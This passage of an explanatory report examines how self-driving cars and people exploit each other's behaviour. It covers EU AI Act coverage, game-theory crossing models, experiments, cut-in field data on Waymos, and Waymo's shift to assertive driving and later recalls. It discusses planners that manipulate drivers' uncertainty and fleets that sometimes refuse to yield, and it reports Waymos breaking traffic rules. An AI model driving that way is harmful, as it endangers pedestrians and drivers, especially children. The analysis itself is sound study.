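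The merging car would probably not violate either ban. The merge is not covert, and a short delay is hardly significant harm. A car designed to keep drivers unsure whether it will avoid a collision comes closer to a violation, especially if someone crashes as a result. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

But the ban, which is in Article 5, may not apply to a car's driving. Article 2(2) covers high-risk AI systems in products that certain other EU laws already regulate, including motor vehicles that need type approval, the official check before a model goes on sale. Taylor Wessing (2025) expects most autonomous driving and assistance systems to count as high-risk. The current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* applies only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 to such systems,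 plus three further articles under certain conditions. Neither the current nor the original wording includes Article 5.

Read literally, this exempts the planner from the ban on manipulation. A court might disagree, because the exemption covers systems "classified as high-risk" and Article 5 prohibits practices regardless of risk class. However, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the general exceptions in Article 2, such as the one for national security, apply to prohibited practices.

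*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that serve only convenience or performance, even inside a regulated product. On the literal reading, Article 5 could therefore apply to a car's shopping assistant but not to the planner that decides whom to cut in front of. The additions to Article 5 explained in the regulation's recitals concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not behaviour on the road.

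If the exemption holds, limits on how a car treats other drivers would have to come mainly from vehicle and traffic rules. One expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) recommends smooth merging and gradual braking, which the study links to expectations of fairness and predictability. A rule based on that advice would spare drivers sudden manoeuvres, but a car could follow it and still merge only ahead of people who are paying attention.

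## Do people exploit robots that are predictably cautious?

A self-driving car can gain by predicting which drivers will brake and merging ahead of them. People can likewise take advantage of a car if they know that it will always stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how pedestrians and self-driving cars would behave towards each other. In the model, as UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* summarises it, the pedestrian gives way to a conventional car but crosses in front of a self-driving one, knowing that it won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law.

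### The crossing game

Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing without traffic lights at the same moment. In this example, which uses invented numbers, whoever gives way loses 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad for either side as losing 1 million seconds, or about 11.5 days.

| | Car goes | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | Both lose 1,000,000 | Car loses 5 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 5 | Both lose 5 |

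If q is the chance that the car goes, crossing costs the pedestrian q × 1,000,000 seconds on average. Waiting always costs 5, so the pedestrian should cross only if

q < 5 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000

If 1 in 10,000 human drivers fails to notice a pedestrian, crossing in front of one means an average loss of 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. A car that always stops poses no such risk, so the pedestrian crosses. Human drivers therefore keep some bargaining power because they might not stop.

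The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the prediction requires people to recognise which cars are automated. If nine in ten cars drive themselves but all cars look alike, an approaching car fails to stop 1 time in 100,000 on average. The risk of crossing is then equivalent to losing 10 seconds on average, so the pedestrian still waits. With these numbers, people start crossing only when fewer than 1 car in 20 has a human driver. Today's robotaxis, however, are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs.

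The car must also have room to stop. The Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) reports that a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked hard but still hit a nine-year-old who had darted into the street. The child was not seriously hurt.

How much time the car loses depends on how many people cross. If pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of r per second, all of them cross at once, and the car needs a clear gap of g seconds, then

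average delay = (exp(r × g) − 1) / r − g

With a gap of 5 seconds, the delay grows much faster than the number of pedestrians:

| One pedestrian every | Car's average delay |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 second | 142 seconds |

A cautious car would therefore lose little on a quiet street but could get stuck in a busy centre, like the robots that freeze in dense crowds. In a blog post about his article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050.

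According to UC Santa Cruz, he also sees a possible benefit, because he thinks self-driving cars may encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians. Whether the pedestrian exploits the car also depends on whether the baseline is the law or what human drivers usually do. Where the law gives pedestrians priority, someone who walks out in front of a car is using a right they already have, even if human drivers usually get away with not stopping.

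### A small chance of not stopping

A car could regain bargaining power by sometimes refusing to give way. If both sides in the crossing game choose at the same moment, there is an equilibrium in which each goes with a probability of 1 in 200,000. But then both nearly always wait and lose 5 seconds.

Real pedestrians and drivers have several chances to react as they approach each other. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, a 2020 review, describes Sequential Chicken, a model by Fox and colleagues that includes these repeated chances. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains the rules. The model divides both paths into squares, and on each turn each side moves either one square (slow) or two (fast). If one chooses slow and the other fast, the faster one passes first. If both choose the same speed, they choose again from closer together.

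The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car is y squares away and the pedestrian x squares away, then

value(y, x) = the equilibrium value of a game with four outcomes: value(y−1, x−1), value(y−1, x−2), value(y−2, x−1) and value(y−2, x−2)

For example, when both are three squares away, they collide if they choose the same speed, because the model does not let either of them stop. Each therefore slows down with a probability of about one half. Further away, where they still have time to resolve the conflict, each is less likely to slow down on any one turn. The probability never reaches 1, so neither can be sure that the other will yield.

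This small chance makes the threat credible, but it also creates the ethical problem. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters with pedestrians a day and refuses to yield in one of every 200,000. Pedestrians who see a car coming will wait, so the threat rarely harms them. But if 1 percent of people step out without looking, the fleet would deliberately hit someone about every 20 days. The victims would often be children or people with poor sight, whom the threat could not have deterred.

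Soni and Fox suggest replacing the collision with a milder penalty, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close. If a near miss is as unpleasant as losing 20 seconds, the car has to come that close in a quarter of encounters to make waiting worthwhile. Nobody has to get hit, but the car would routinely intimidate people, and passing close leaves less room for error.

Researchers tested the Sequential Chicken model with 27 people, who each crossed the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to take small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any time. The vehicle used the model to choose its speed, treating a collision as being as bad as losing 100 seconds. As the model predicts, people became more likely to have yielded the closer they got. But their behaviour fitted a model in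 which a collision was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, perhaps because a collision at that speed would hardly have hurt and they expected the passenger to prevent it.

The vehicle won 43 percent of the conflicts, but this figure is weak evidence about its bargaining power. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards an even split. The experiment also lacked a comparison vehicle that always yielded.

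The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. This is a small but direct example of people taking advantage of a vehicle they are sure will stop.

### How drivers treat cars they recognise as automated

People can treat a car differently because of how it drives or because of what they think it is. To separate these causes, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 2022) had the same professional driver drive the same car on a Dutch road in two conditions. In one, the car had a fake sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

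The 18 participants, all men, watched the car approach and lowered a hand at the last moment they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to drive itself (p = 0.001). They also left a shorter distance after overtaking it. Their following distance did not differ significantly, with half keeping further back from the "self-driving" car and half coming closer.

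Before the last three encounters with the "self-driving" car, some participants read that it avoided risks and could predict other road users accurately. Their average gap shrank from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, and the drop immediately after they read this was significant (p = 0.042). Participants who read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings showed no significant change. This fits the crossing game, in which people cross because they trust the car to stop. But each group had only eight or nine people, and nobody pulled out, so a bad decision carried no risk.

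An earlier simulator study, TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), found less evidence that drivers exploit automated cars. Sixty British drivers crossed a stream of traffic in which either 20 or 80 percent of the cars were automated, and all the cars behaved identically. Participants accepted smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, but the gaps they accepted in front of automated and human-driven cars did not differ significantly. In a second task, they could pull out to overtake in front of an approaching car, but most waited for it to pass, whether or not it was automated. TRL suggests that people knew too little about automated cars to treat them differently, and notes that patient drivers were over-represented in the study.

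Time pressure and attitudes may matter too. Soni and colleagues cite a German simulator study in which 17 drivers in a hurry were more likely to pull out in front of automated cars. They also cite a Chinese field test with ten drivers, in which those who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely and sceptics stayed further back.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares how people cut in front of a Waymo with how they cut in front of nearby human drivers. It uses Waymo recordings from public roads, which researchers also use to train predictors.

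| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the driver cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median slowing of the car behind over the next 2 seconds | 2.42 km/h | 1.42 km/h |

The typical gap was about 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo, and most of the difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). But very small gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo, which doesn't fit the idea that people push in wherever they can.

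Alhuraish and colleagues also count the drivers' speed as evidence of exploitation. The typical driver who cut in front of the Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for those who cut in front of human drivers. But a driver who is faster than the car behind is pulling away from it, so the same gap is safer. The two vehicles were getting closer in only 61 of the 706 cases, and a time to collision can be calculated only when they are.

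The researchers acknowledge that the Waymo's own driving could explain some of the result, because it leaves more space ahead, which may give people room to move in. They also can't tell whether drivers are deliberately exploiting the car or have correctly learned that a Waymo brakes smoothly. Either way, the car typically slowed by only 1 km/h more than a human driver did.

### Blocking a robotaxi on purpose

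The crossing game doesn't describe someone who stands in front of a robotaxi to stop it. Unlike a driver who takes a short gap, that person isn't trying to save time, so they don't lose 5 seconds by staying where they are.

SFist, a San Francisco news site, retells a New York Times report of an attack in the city in January 2026. For six minutes, a man punched the windows of a Waymo with three people inside and shouted at them for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car, and nobody took control of it remotely. The car drove off once the man had moved far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another occupied Waymo and tried to open its doors. That passenger said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because a driver might have panicked and because the car's cameras were recording.

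These attackers relied on the car's caution, as a pedestrian who crosses early does, but they also stopped the passengers from leaving. Making the car more assertive at junctions would not solve this, because it could still escape only by driving at someone. The reports do not show how often such attacks happen.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars used to be easy to take advantage of. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, recalls in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a driver and a Waymo reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the driver go first.

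By June 2025 this had begun to change. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), which draws on a San Francisco Chronicle report, describes Waymos starting to roll forward before a pedestrian had completely cleared the crosswalk. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness". David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers. He said the company's data showed they were also safer, but SFist had not seen those data.

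In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, who said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick said this assertiveness was necessary for operating at scale in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

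Other people described less welcome changes. One pedestrian said a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents, and the company told Bindley it did not intend its cars to break rules. In the 2026 column, the Los Angeles Times writer describes her Waymo nudging into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left while other drivers glared. She connects this to the new programming, but as a passenger she could not know why the car did it.

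Several recalls and restrictions followed:

- In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some had passed school buses that were displaying red lights and a stop arm, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
- In May 2026, it paused freeway rides because of problems in construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that it resumed the rides in July.
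- On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).
- On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.
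- Later that month, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

None of these reports identifies assertive driving as a cause. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is a different problem from how assertively they enter gaps in traffic. Waymo had also begun driverless rides on California freeways only in November 2025, so the cars were driving on a new kind of road as well as in a new style.

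The crash figures are also inconclusive. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. The falling rate is some evidence against a large increase in danger, but many other things changed over the same period, and a crash rate doesn't count the drivers who had to brake when a Waymo pushed in.

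### What courtesy costs once people adapt

A courteous car gives people a reason to exaggerate how much they mind it merging in front of them. In the merging example, the car gains 1 by merging and the driver loses 0.7, so a car with a courtesy weight of 1 has a net gain of 0.3. If the driver speeds up whenever the car nudges towards the lane, the planner may estimate the driver's loss at more than 1, and the car will wait. If every driver learned to do this, the car would never merge, and drivers who really did mind would be no better off than those who were pretending.

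Transparency has a different drawback: the car loses if people would otherwise have waited out of uncertainty and let it pass. If the car is going to give way anyway, a clear signal lets the pedestrian cross at once, which saves them 5 seconds without any loss to the car. A car that clearly shows it is about to take its turn may even gain, which is close to what Margines says about predictability.

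A car that drives assertively but still brakes for anyone who refuses to yield can keep its turn only as long as people don't test it. Drivers studied by Sagheb and colleagues were resisting a predictable car by their twelfth encounter.
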